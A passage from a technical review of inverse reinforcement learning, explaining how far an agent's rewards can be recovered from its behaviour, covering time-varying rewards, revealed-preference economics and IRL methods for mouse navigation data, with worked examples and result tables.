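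One of the $n$ free numbers is trivial. If $v$ has the same value $c$ in every state, all rewards rise by $(1-\gamma)c$, which does not change any choice in any environment. This leaves one number that matters in the two rooms, the difference between $v(W)$ and $v(N)$, and 126 in the maze.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues offer a general way to decide whether an ambiguity matters. They group all the rewards that would produce the same data. Even with unlimited data, a method could end up with any reward in the same group as the true one. The ambiguity is harmless for whatever the observer wants to calculate if the result would be the same for every reward in that group.

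The approach can also compare kinds of data. Suppose a person repeatedly judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better, and makes more errors when the two are close in value. With unlimited judgements of this kind on pieces of any length, the observer could recover the reward for every possible transition. A person who never made an error would reveal less, because their answers would give only the order of the pieces and not the size of the differences between them. The extra information depends on the errors having exactly the form the observer assumes.

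Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a soft-optimal agent in an unchanged environment, all the rewards compatible with its policy rank every possible policy in the same order. An observer can therefore use any of these rewards to imitate the agent, find the best policy for it or judge which of two routes would suit it better. This holds even if $\lambda$ is unknown, since that only leaves the overall scale of the rewards open.

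If an agent always acts optimally, the rewards compatible with its behaviour agree on which policies are best, but they disagree on how to rank the others except in trivial environments. An observer could therefore copy the agent but might not be able to tell which of two inferior options it would prefer if the best one were unavailable.

As long as the rooms stay as they are, the two rewards seem to be two ways of writing down the same preferences, at least for an observer who cares only about what the agent does, so it makes no sense to ask which is real. Skalse and Abate are more interested in people's motives, so they want the inferred reward to match the true one as closely as possible. In the rooms, that would mean knowing whether the agent would still avoid the exit if going through it had different consequences.

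### When the environment changes

Suppose someone rebuilds the exit from the water room so that it leads back into it. Both actions in W then lead to the same room, so the agent's choice depends only on their immediate rewards. It would stay 80% of the time under the first reward in the table, but only about once in 2,000 choices under the second. Behaviour in the original rooms fits both rewards equally well, so it can't show which forecast is right.

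A little algebra shows where the disagreement comes from. Let $w(s)$ be the difference between the observer's choice of $v$ and the agent's true value function, and let $T'$ be the new transition probabilities. The observer's reward is then a shaped version of the true one, which is harmless in the new environment, plus the error

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \big(T'(s'|s,a) - T(s'|s,a)\big)\, w(s').$$

With the rebuilt exit, this term separates the two forecasts. The action that used to lead from W to N now leads back to W, and a difference of 10 in $v(W)$ adds $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ to that action's reward. If $w$ is the same in every state, the error is zero because the changes in probability add up to zero.

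This agrees with an earlier result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, which they cite in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An observer can predict exactly how an agent would behave under every small change in the transition probabilities only if they know the reward up to a constant.

Skalse and Abate reach a bleaker conclusion by letting the reward depend on where an action leads as well as on the action. If a lever gives water half the time, a reward of 1,000 for getting water and −1,000 for getting nothing averages zero. So does a reward of zero for both, and the agent would pull the lever equally often under either. If the chance of water rises to 51%, the first reward averages 20, or −20 with its signs reversed, while the second still averages zero. They prove that if the transition probabilities change at all, some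 of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as different as possible in the new environment, on a scale that measures how differently they rank policies. Changing the discount factor has the same effect through potential shaping, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next.

These are worst cases, and the example needs very large rewards that happen to cancel. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that rewards are limited in size and depend only on the state and action. They find that observing one agent in one environment can then be enough to forecast behaviour approximately after a sufficiently small change in $T$. The error term suggests why the two conclusions are compatible. A small change in $T$ causes little error if $w$ is moderate, but no change is small enough if $w$ can be arbitrarily large. The guarantee therefore depends on the observer having good reason to assume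 that the rewards are limited.

We can also narrow the candidates by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. In the two rooms, the only rewards that then fit make a moment in W worth 1.54 more than a moment in N, whichever action the agent takes. These rewards differ from one another only by a constant, which doesn't matter. The forecast for the rebuilt exit is then 50%, because neither action is better in itself. Behaviour can't confirm this assumption, but it could refute it. For example, no reward of this kind would fit if the agent stayed with the water 80% of the time but left the nest only 60% of the time.

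Even this assumption fails if the agent's actions don't affect what happens. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, in which the agent has a 75% chance of landing in the worthless state whatever it does. The agent chooses its actions at random, and a reward with the opposite sign explains this behaviour perfectly. In a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, a policy based on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 units of value.

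Behaviour also cannot reveal the rewards of states that the agent has no way to reach. No observation of the mouse could show what it would do for food in a sealed chamber, though this matters only if someone opens the chamber.

### What more data can buy

Real observers don't know the policy exactly, but more data helps with this part of the problem. In the water room, the agent values staying 1.39 more than leaving. An observer who watched 100 choices there would typically misjudge this difference by about 0.25, and after 10,000 choices the typical error would be about 0.025. Rare actions require more data, so if the agent left only 1% of the time, the observer would need about 16 times as many choices for the same precision.

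In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from the water, and that the observer must estimate the weights. They prove that with $n$ recorded trajectories, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ once $n$ is large enough. The mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour shrinks at the same rate, whereas earlier guarantees for it shrank only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the guaranteed mismatch therefore takes about twice as much data instead of four times.

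They also prove that no method can do much better when the environment has no randomness and the model of the agent is correct. Any estimator will then sometimes have a squared error of order $1/n$, even if the observer already knows roughly what the weights are.

These rates weight errors in the reward by how much they affect behaviour, so potential shaping, which has no effect, doesn't count as an error. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use the same measure to work out how much an observer can learn about each possible change to the reward. The more sensitive the policy is to a change, the fewer trajectories the observer needs to detect it. If the sensitivity is zero, no number of trajectories is enough. Chance variation in the data can still push an estimate in the direction of these undetectable changes,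 so their method removes those directions before fitting. They are mainly interested in choosing new environments where behaviour would reveal the hidden parts of the reward.

Progress is slower when the observer can't list the states in a table. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, consider states described by $d$ continuous numbers and show that the formula of Cao and colleagues still gives all the compatible rewards. If $\beta$ measures how smoothly the agent's values vary from one state to another, the squared error shrinks roughly as

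$$N^{-2\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

where $N$ is the number of observed steps. With $\beta = 1$ and two numbers to describe a state, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data, and with ten numbers it takes 64 times as much. Steps from a single long recording also count for less than independent ones, because each depends on the last. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this exponent, even for an observer who already knows $v$.

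To get a single answer, Belomestny and colleagues choose the compatible reward whose square is smallest on average, weighted by how often the agent receives each value. In the two rooms, this gives 0.29 for staying in W, −0.47 for leaving W, −1.16 for staying in N and −0.40 for leaving N. These values predict that the agent would stay 68% of the time with the rebuilt exit. More data would make them more precise, but would not bring them closer to the agent's actual reward unless that reward happened to be the smallest one. Belomestny and colleagues accept this and describe their choice as a representative of the compatible rewards.

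An observer can instead report all the rewards compatible with the behaviour, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does for data from several imperfect agents. For the rebuilt exit, the full set allows any forecast between 0 and 100%. If the observer had good reason to think that every reward lay between −2 and 2, the range would narrow to 24–93%.

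## What is lost when the reward may change at every step?

An observer who knows an agent's soft-optimal policy perfectly still cannot fully determine its reward. One number remains free for every state if the reward function is fixed over time, and one for every state at every step if it may change from one step to the next.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, state this result for an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, $H$. The agent has a time-varying reward, which means that its reward function $r_t$ may differ at each step $t$, and so may its policy $\pi_t$. Take any function $\nu_t(s)$ that gives a number to each state at each step, and set it to zero after the last step. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward

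$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \nu_{t+1}(s') + \nu_t(s)$$

then produces exactly the observed policy, and $\nu_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ at step $t$. To check this, work backwards from the last step. Adding the discounted value of what follows to the reward gives $Q_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a|s) + \nu_t(s)$. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the soft value of the state is $\nu_t(s)$, and the policy is $\pi_t$.

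The result comes from Cao and colleagues, who also allow for a known reward at the end. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to continuous states and actions. They prove that two time-varying rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only in situations the agent never meets or by potential shaping, with a potential that may change at every step.

Shehab and colleagues test their methods on a grid of 25 cells. At each of 50 steps, an agent can move in one of four directions or stay put, so the reward consists of $25 \times 5 \times 50 = 6{,}250$ numbers. The policy supplies four independent probabilities for each cell at each step, or 5,000 in all, which leaves 1,250 numbers free.

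A fifth of the unknowns are therefore free, the same share as for a constant reward and an agent with no deadline. But the free numbers can now vary over time, so the observer's choice of them can create or hide a change of goal. An observer who sets $\nu_t$ to zero everywhere gets $r_t = \log \pi_t$ and interprets every change in behaviour as a change in reward. An observer who chooses $\nu_t$ differently can attribute some of those changes to planning.

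### A change of goal that never happened

Suppose the agent in the two rooms, one with water (W) and one with a nest (N), acts for only two steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$. On the first step it heads for the water with probability 0.8, whichever room it is in. On the second it heads for the nest with probability 0.8. A changing reward and a constant reward fit this behavior equally well. Setting $\nu_t$ to zero gives the changing one, which matches how the behavior seems, that the agent wanted water and then wanted to go home.

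| Explanation | Stay in W | Leave W | Stay in N | Leave N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing goal, first step | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Changing goal, second step | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Constant goal, both steps | 1.47 | 2.86 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

We can verify the last row by starting with the second step, where only the immediate rewards matter because nothing follows. In W, leaving is worth 1.39 more than staying, and in N it is worth 1.39 less. A difference of 1.39, or $\log 4$, means the agent takes the better action 80% of the time, so it heads for the nest as required.

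The value of being in each room before that step is

$$V(W) = \log(e^{1.47} + e^{2.86}) \approx 3.08, \qquad V(N) = \log(e^{-0.22} + e^{-1.61}) \approx 0.$$

On the first step, staying in W is therefore worth $1.47 + 0.9 \times 3.08 = 4.24$, and leaving is worth 2.86. In N, leaving is worth $-1.61 + 0.9 \times 3.08 = 1.16$, and staying is worth −0.22. In each room the two values again differ by 1.39, apart from rounding, so the agent chooses the water 80% of the time from either room.

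The constant reward is highest for walking out of the water room, so the agent goes to the water on the first step in order to leave on the second. Its behaviour changes because time is running out. An observer who looked for the explanation with the fewest goal switches would report none, even if the agent's goal had switched.

The two explanations predict different behavior if the agent had a third step. With the constant reward, it would head for the water on the first two steps and for the nest only on the last. If its goal changed after the first step and then stayed fixed, it would head for the nest on both remaining steps.

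This confusion depends on the deadline. A soft-optimal agent with a constant reward and no deadline follows the same policy at every step.

### What a constant reward cannot explain

Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning True Objectives* that an agent with a deadline usually changes its policy over time even when its reward is constant, but that a constant reward can produce only some changing policies. They test whether it could have produced a given policy by checking whether a system of linear equations has a solution.

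If the reward is constant, only the difference in value between the two rooms can make the agent act differently on the two steps, and this difference shifts its log-odds of heading for the water equally in both rooms. In the example, the probability of heading for the water falls from 80% to 20% in both. If it fell from 80% to 20% in W but only from 80% to 50% in N, no constant reward would fit, and the observer could conclude that the reward had changed, provided the rest of the model was right.

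The two-room example has only one condition of this kind, so a constant reward can easily fit the policy even when the agent's reward really switches. On the grid this would be much harder, because a constant reward would have to reproduce 5,000 independent probabilities with only 125 numbers. If one did fit a perfectly known policy there, the fit would probably not be a coincidence.

If the reward stays the same at every step, a deadline can help the observer. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the policy determines such a reward up to an added constant. Roughly, the agent must be able to be in any state at some common step, and its possible paths must be varied enough. The two rooms meet these conditions when the agent has two steps. Its policy at the last step reveals the immediate rewards within each room, and its policy at the step before reveals how much more it values one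 room than the other. The last row of the table is therefore the only unchanging reward that fits, up to an added constant.

*Learning True Objectives* reports a similar result for a 25-cell grid with 15 steps. When the reward stayed the same over time, the policy determined it up to an added constant from any starting cell, but not if the agent had to move at every step. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, an agent that has to move alternates between black and white. It then receives a bonus for white cells at the same times whatever it does, so its behaviour can't reveal the bonus.

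The observer must also know how much the agent values the final state. An experimenter can stop filming a mouse after 50 steps, but the mouse has no reason to plan as though nothing comes next. If the final state's value is unknown, the observer can shape a reward that is constant over time with any potential and adjust the final value to match, which brings back all the ambiguity of the case without a deadline.

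### Assuming few switches

To choose among the remaining candidates, Shehab and colleagues propose two alternative assumptions about how rewards change. One is that the reward stays constant for long stretches and switches rarely. Among all the time-varying rewards that reproduce the policy, they look for one with the fewest switches, using an algorithm that works backwards:

1. Start after the last step, where the value of every state is zero.
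2. Find the longest stretch ending there that a single constant reward can explain. For any proposed stretch, this means checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution.
3. Record a switch at the start of the stretch, along with the reward and the value of each state at that point.
4. Treat those values as what follows, and repeat until the stretch reaches the first step.

In step 2, the algorithm can find each switch without trying every possible length. A reward that explains a stretch also explains any part of it, so the algorithm can keep halving the range where the switch could lie. With 50 steps, this takes about six checks per switch.

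The algorithm greedily makes each stretch as long as possible, without considering the effect on earlier ones. This still gives the fewest possible switches, because whether a constant reward can explain a stretch does not depend on what comes after it. If the later values change by some function $w(s)$, adding $w$ to the values at every step of the stretch and shaping the constant reward to match restores the fit. The published proof adjusts the reward only at the final step, so the reward would no longer be constant, but shaping it at every step repairs the argument.

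Several explanations may have equally few switches. Shehab and colleagues prove that, if switches are counted back from the end, the algorithm places each one at least as early as any other explanation does. It therefore gives the earliest possible time for each switch, which may not be the most likely time.

#### Agents that do not see the change coming

The model also assumes that the agent knows how its reward will change and plans for it. An agent that wants water until step 25 and the nest afterwards will set off for the nest before step 25. This assumption suits an animal that can anticipate its own hunger, but not Bailey's simulated creatures, and it may not suit other agents that revise their goals as they act.

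If the agent instead always plans as though its present goal will last until the end, the reasoning about $w$ shows that a single switch at step 25 would still fit its behaviour, but the inferred reward for the earlier steps would be wrong. The agent ignores the future value of the nest, so to account for why the agent did not leave sooner, the algorithm would overestimate how much it wanted to head for the water.

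### Assuming few features

The other assumption allows the reward to change at every step but requires it to be a mixture of a few features:

$$r_t(s,a) = c_1(t)\, f_1(s,a) + \dots + c_K(t)\, f_K(s,a).$$

Each feature $f_k$ is a fixed pattern of rewards, such as 1 for being at the water and 0 elsewhere, and its weight $c_k(t)$ can vary over time. Many IRL methods need the observer to supply the features, but here the observer has to find the features, their number and their weights.

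Shehab and colleagues arrange the rewards in a matrix with a row for each combination of state and action and a column for each step. For the grid, the matrix has 125 rows and 50 columns. If $K$ features are enough, every column is a mixture of the same $K$ patterns, so the rank of the matrix is at most $K$. Finding the matrix of lowest rank is generally too hard, so they instead minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure the size of its independent patterns. Minimising this norm is efficient, and the result often has low rank.

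The two assumptions can disagree about whether a goal has changed at all. In the two rooms, an observer who minimises the nuclear norm gets these rewards:

| Step | Stay in W | Leave W | Stay in N | Leave N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| Second | −0.36 | 1.02 | 0.36 | −1.02 |

The second row is −1.75 times the first, so one feature is enough, and its weight changes sign. The agent seems to have reversed its goal, although counting switches led to the opposite conclusion for the same behaviour. A constant reward also needs only one feature, but the nuclear norm penalises large rewards as well as extra features, and it is 4.78 for the best constant reward and 1.77 for this one. We can't tell from the behaviour which penalty is right, because both rewards reproduce it exactly.

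Shehab and colleagues tested this method on an agent with one reward feature for a home cell and one for a water cell, with weights that drifted at random. The method recovered both features, with less noise than the dynamic IRL of Ashwood and colleagues. However, infinitely many pairs of features can produce the same rewards, so Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. An observer who didn't know the true features might have found "water plus home" and "water minus home" instead. The test therefore shows that the method found the right family of rewards, but not that it could identify which two things the agent cared about.

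### How many runs it takes

Shehab and colleagues also tested how well the switching algorithm works when the observer has to estimate the policy from recorded trajectories. They gave the agent random rewards that switched at five random times during its 50 steps. Each switch added a random amount to every reward, up to a maximum that rose from 0.1 to 0.4 over the run. They repeated this with ten reward functions.

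Because of small errors in the estimated policy, almost no constant reward would fit exactly, so Shehab and colleagues calculate an error margin for each estimated probability and accept any reward that fits within the margins. The table gives the average number of switches found and the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the inferred stretches match the true ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random division.

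| Trajectories | Switches found (true number: 5) | Agreement with true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Policy known exactly | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The algorithm never found more than five switches. With less data the margins are wider, and a history with fewer switches fits within them. If the agents were spread evenly over the grid, 200,000 trajectories would give 8,000 visits to each cell at each step. For an action with probability 0.2, the margin on the log probability would be about 0.14, larger than any change in reward at the smallest switch. With 8 million trajectories it would be about 0.02. The number of switches found is therefore better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

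The test needed this much data partly because the changes in reward were small and Shehab and colleagues set the margins at a confidence level of 99.99%. At 95%, margins of the same width would need about 2.7 times less data, but about 300 of the 6,250 estimated probabilities could fall outside their margins, and the algorithm might report switches that never happened. A sudden change from wanting water to wanting the nest would presumably be easier to detect, but Ashwood and colleagues had only 200 trips by mice to work with.

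### Predicting behaviour in a new grid

Shehab and colleagues tested whether an inferred reward still predicts behaviour in new conditions. They inferred a reward for the two-feature agent from its exact policy in an open grid, then used it to predict the agent's behaviour in one grid with barriers and another with "sticky" cells, which hold the agent with probability 0.8 whatever it does. The scores are log-likelihoods of the agent's actual behaviour, so values closer to zero are better.

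| Basis for the prediction | Grid with barriers | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The few-features reward closed about 94% of the gap between copying the old policy and using the true reward in the grid with barriers, and 73% in the sticky one. The constant reward did worse than copying in both grids, even though its method received the true features in advance. Dynamic IRL did worse than copying in one grid and better in the other. Inferring a badly chosen reward can therefore be less useful for prediction than inferring none.

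The test suited the few-features method, because the true reward did consist of two features and the observer knew the policy exactly. Shehab and colleagues also don't report how much the scores would vary between agents. The result supports the method for agents that fit its assumption, but the observer needs some other reason to think a particular agent does.

### Each moment happens once

All these results require the observer to know or estimate how likely the agent is to take each action in each state at each step. One long recording is enough for a constant policy, but Cao and colleagues point out that a changing policy requires many separate trajectories. The faster learning rates proved by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also depend on the number of independent trajectories, which extending a single recording would not increase.

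In the grid experiment, the reward changes at the same steps in all 8 million trajectories. An agent that forms and revises its own goals goes through each step only once. In a single trajectory of 50 steps, it visits at most 50 of the 1,250 combinations of cell and step, and takes one action in each. Estimating its action probabilities by counting would give that action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0.

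At the confidence level used in the experiment, the formula gives an error margin of 2.2 for a probability estimated from one visit. Probabilities range from 0 to 1, so a margin this wide rules out no possible value. To reduce the margin to 0.2, the observer would need 124 visits to the same cell at the same step. In an open-ended environment, the agent may not meet the same situation twice at any step.

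An observer could assume that the goal stays roughly constant for a while and pool visits from neighbouring steps. A long window of steps may blur a change of goal, while a short one may contain too few choices to measure anything. The observer therefore needs some idea of how fast the goal changes before choosing the window's length.

### Pooling individuals

The other way to get more data is to combine data from many individuals and treat them as repeated runs of one agent. This works if they all have the same reward at the same time. Otherwise, the inferred reward can be one that none of them has.

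Suppose half the agents in the two rooms always head for the water with probability 0.8, and the other half always head for the nest with probability 0.8. After the first step, 80% of the agents in W are water-lovers. The proportion of agents in W that stay there on the next step is therefore

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

By the same calculation, 68% of the agents in N stay in N. An observer who pooled the agents would see a single agent that tends to stay where it is, and would infer that it dislikes moving. No choice of $\nu_t$ can correct this mistake, because the free numbers cancel when the reward advantage of staying over leaving in W is added to the same advantage in N. The sum is 1.51 for the pooled agent and zero for every real agent.

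Pooling can also make sudden changes look gradual. If every agent abruptly switches from water to the nest, but each at a different time, the pooled probability of heading for the water will fall smoothly from 80% to 20%. Halfway through, the average agent will seem indifferent between the rooms, even though no individual agent is ever indifferent.

### The smallest change in taste

Economists have long had to work with few observations of each person. A shopper may face a particular set of prices only once, so economists ask whether any stable preferences could explain all the shopper's purchases. This approach, called revealed preference, assumes that people always buy the best basket they can afford.

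Suppose that tobacco costs £2 a packet and food £1 a unit, and a shopper buys four packets and two units of food. Later tobacco costs £1 and food £2, and the shopper buys two packets and four units of food. The shopper spends £10 each time, and the other basket would have cost £8. No stable preferences can explain this if the shopper always prefers having more, because each time the shopper rejected the other basket even though it was cheaper.

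Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, calculate the smallest change in taste that would explain a set of purchases. They write the shopper's utility in period $t$ as

$$u_t(q) = b(q) + \alpha_t q_1,$$

where $q$ is the basket, $b$ is a base utility that never changes, $q_1$ is the amount of one good, such as tobacco, and $\alpha_t$ is the shopper's changing taste for it. For any two periods $s$ and $t$, the purchases must satisfy

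$$b(q_s) - b(q_t) + \alpha_t (q_{1,s} - q_{1,t}) \leq m_t\, p_t \cdot (q_s - q_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the list of prices and $m_t$ is the value to the shopper of an extra pound. In words, exchanging the basket bought in period $t$ for the other one would not have brought enough extra utility to justify the difference in cost. Taking the first period's taste as the baseline, a computer then finds the values of $\alpha_t$ with the smallest sum of squares that satisfy all these conditions. In the example, a packet of tobacco must have become worth over £1 less to the shopper than the base utility alone would imply.

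Adams and colleagues prove that if the amount of tobacco differs in every period, changes in the taste for tobacco alone can explain any purchases, because the taste can always shift enough to outweigh every other comparison between baskets. In IRL the observer has a free number for every state at every step, and here one free number per period is enough to make the theory irrefutable. The smallest change in taste that can explain the purchases is therefore a lower bound, like the smallest number of switches, and the shopper's tastes may have changed much more.

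Revealed preference can use a single purchase because the shopper chose it over every other basket they could have afforded. This requires strong assumptions. One is that shoppers make no mistakes, so a careless purchase can look like a change of taste. The version that Adams and colleagues use also assumes that shoppers choose in each period without regard to other periods, so a purchase made to prepare for a later period would distort the result. Adams and colleagues use data from every second year partly to weaken the effect of smoking habits.

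Their application also had to pool individuals, because the survey they used to study British smokers between 1980 and 2000 interviewed different households each year. They followed people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, split them by education, and ranked each group by the share of spending that went on tobacco. They then treated whoever was at a given rank, such as the 75th percentile, as the same smoker over time. Rising tobacco prices alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group. Tastes had shifted further among the better educated, but the difference was not statistically significant for heavy smokers.

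Ranking people avoids inventing an average smoker, but it assumes that everyone keeps the same rank within their group. Adams and colleagues call this assumption "strong but not incredible". If a heavy smoker and a light smoker exchanged habits, the distribution would stay the same and the method would detect no change in taste, although both people had changed. Checking for this would require following the same people over time.

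## How do current methods recover rewards that drift or switch?

Researchers can film the same laboratory mouse for hours, but they observe each moment only once, so they have to assume something about how its rewards change. Some assume drift, in which the reward changes a little at every step. Others assume switching, in which the animal has a few fixed reward functions and moves abruptly between them. The fewest-switches algorithm of Shehab and colleagues also detects switches, but it starts from an accurate estimate of the policy at every step, whereas neuroscientists have to work with a few hundred recordings, or with one long recording of one animal.

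### Rewards that drift

Much of the later work starts from dynamic IRL, which Ashwood and colleagues introduced in 2022. The reward for being at location $s$ at time $t$ is

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s).$$

Each $u_k$ is a goal map, a table that gives a reward to every location, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight of that map at time $t$. A "water" map might have a high value at the port and zero elsewhere. The maps stay fixed, so the reward changes only when the weights change. If the water map's weight falls steadily from 2 to 0.5 while a similar home map's weight rises steadily from 0.5 to 2, the mouse starts out preferring the port, values both places equally at the halfway point, and ends up preferring home.

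Goal maps leave far fewer numbers to estimate. For a 20-second trip through a maze with 127 locations, a separate reward for every location at every second would take 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights take 294. The weights also follow a random walk,

$$\alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

so each weight is most likely to stay near its last value. The smaller $\sigma$ is, the more slowly the model expects the animal's wants to change.

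Dynamic IRL assumes that at each step the animal follows the soft-optimal policy for its current reward, as though that reward would never change. Unlike the agents that Shehab and colleagues model, the modelled animal doesn't prepare for changes in what it wants. If a real mouse headed home because it expected to be tired soon, dynamic IRL would estimate that it already wanted to be home.

#### What a location-only reward can explain

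The reward in dynamic IRL depends on where the mouse is but not on what it does there. This removes most of the ambiguity that potential shaping causes. In a maze where actions always succeed, the immediate reward is the same for every action at a location, so it cancels when we compare moving to a neighbouring location $s'$ with staying at $s$:

$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{move to } s' \mid s)}{\pi(\text{stay} \mid s)} = \gamma\,\big(V(s') - V(s)\big).$$

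An observer can therefore infer the difference in value between neighbouring locations from how often the mouse moves on instead of staying. An observer who also knows $\gamma$ can add up these differences across the maze to work out every value, and then every reward, up to an added constant.

The same formula limits the behaviour the model can explain. If a mouse at a junction is four times as likely to step into a dead end as to stay where it is, then once in the dead end it must be four times as likely to stay there as to go back. A mouse that enters one dead end after another and leaves each at once breaks this rule, and no reward that depends only on location can reproduce its behaviour unless the reward changes between entering and leaving.

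#### Fitting the maps and weights

Ashwood and colleagues fit the model by adjusting the maps and the weights in turn:

1. Start with random maps and weights.
2. Compute the reward at each time step and solve the soft value recursion to get the policy for that step.
3. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the maps to make the recorded actions more probable, with a penalty for large values.
4. Recompute the policies. Keep the maps fixed and adjust the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, with a penalty, which comes from the random walk, for rapid changes.
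5. Repeat from step 2 until the fit stops improving.

This procedure can't determine the number of maps, because adding a map never worsens the best fit to the same data. Ashwood and colleagues therefore set aside a fifth of the trajectories and choose the number of maps, $\sigma$, $\gamma$ and the penalty on the maps to maximize the probability of those trajectories, called the held-out likelihood. All the methods that follow rely on this measure.

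The first test of the method used 200 simulated trajectories of 50 steps each in a grid of 25 cells. The simulated agent preferred water for about the first 25 steps and home by the end. Two maps predicted the held-out trajectories as well as three did, and the fitted maps and weights closely matched the true ones after rescaling. The simulated rewards followed the same random walk that the method assumes, so the test shows that the fitting works when the model is correct.

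### Two hundred similar trips

Ashwood and colleagues fit one set of weights to all the mice's trips through the labyrinth. They treat the fourth second of one mouse's trip as the same moment as the fourth second of another's, which makes sense only if the trips are alike, so they used a clustering algorithm to select similar ones. Each of the ten thirsty mice made more than 100 trips, so the 200 in the study are less than a fifth of the total. The selection also left out roughly the first 25 trips by each mouse, which the researchers welcomed because they weren't studying how the mice learned the maze.

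Two reward maps were enough to explain the behavior of the thirsty mice, one with a high reward at the water port and one with a high reward at home. Changes in the weights on these maps produced the shift from port to home after about six seconds. When the researchers allowed a third map, it repeated the water map.

A second group of ten mice had not been deprived of water, and their maze had no port. From 207 of their trips, the method again recovered a home map, along with one that Ashwood and colleagues call "explore". The explore map assigns rewards to many places in the maze, with a particularly high value at a spot near the entrance and a very low value at home. Its weight is positive early in the trip, and the home map's weight rises later. The label "explore" is an interpretation, since a mouse that only wanted to leave its nest for a while could produce a similar map.

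The home reward probably rises partly because of how the researchers divided the recording into trips. Each trip starts when the mouse leaves home and ends when it returns, so even a mouse that wandered at random would end every trip at home. A model that uses the time since the start of the trip can therefore easily infer a growing attraction to home.

Dynamic IRL predicted the held-out trips much better than two methods with a constant reward did. This was almost inevitable for the thirsty mice, because a mouse on a direct run to the port and back passes each junction twice, in opposite directions. A constant reward that depends only on location produces the same policy both times, so at best it gives each direction a probability of one half and loses one bit per choice compared with a perfect forecast. Any model whose policy can change over time could do better. The comparison is good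 evidence that a mouse's location doesn't determine its next move, but it provides little evidence about why.

### Hidden modes

*Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jha, Geadah and Pillow, 2024) replaces dynamic IRL, which two of the three researchers had helped invent, with a method that allows switching. They objected that dynamic IRL had to pool trips from several animals and could not represent distinct states of mind. They also noted that the rewards it inferred seemed to switch abruptly, even though the model favoured smooth change. The new method, discrete dynamic IRL, gives the animal a hidden mode that determines which of several reward functions is in force.

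In 2014, Surana and Srivastava published a switching model for surveillance that did not need the number of modes in advance but required heavy computation. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet followed in 2015 with "locally consistent" rewards, where the chance of a switch can depend on the agent's location. In hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the method in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, the researcher must choose the number of modes. Both this method and discrete dynamic IRL assume that the chance of a switch depends only on the current mode.

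#### How the fitting loop works

Most of these methods use expectation–maximisation, because the observer knows neither the rewards nor which mode the animal was in at each step. The procedure starts with guessed rewards and uses them to work out which mode the animal was probably in at each step. It then uses those estimates to infer a separate reward for each mode, and repeats both tasks with the new rewards.

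The forward–backward algorithm does the first task without listing every possible sequence of modes, of which there are more than $10^{238}$ with three modes and 500 steps. It passes through the record once from the start, computing the probability of each mode at each step given everything so far, and once from the end, computing how well each mode fits what comes later. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the probability of each mode at each step given the whole record.

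Suppose the agent in the two rooms heads for the water with probability 0.8 in water mode and for the nest with probability 0.8 in nest mode. It starts in either mode with equal probability and keeps its mode with probability 0.9 at each step. If it heads for the water twice and then for the nest, those three choices give a 44% probability that it was in nest mode at the third. If its next two choices are both for the water, that probability falls to 13%, and the third choice looks like a slip. If they are both for the nest, it rises to 80%.

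In the second task, the observer re-estimates each reward from the whole record and gives each step a weight equal to the probability of that mode. Each reward function $r_z$, with its policy $\pi_z$, is chosen to maximise

$$\sum_t p(z_t = z \mid \text{record})\, \log \pi_z(a_t \mid s_t).$$

In the example with two more choices for the nest, the third choice counts 80% towards the nest reward and 20% towards the water reward. The observer also updates the chances of switching, then repeats the first task with the new estimates. Each exact round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the loop can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones and yet may not be the best overall. Jha and colleagues therefore started from up to ten random guesses for each setting.

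#### One mouse at a time

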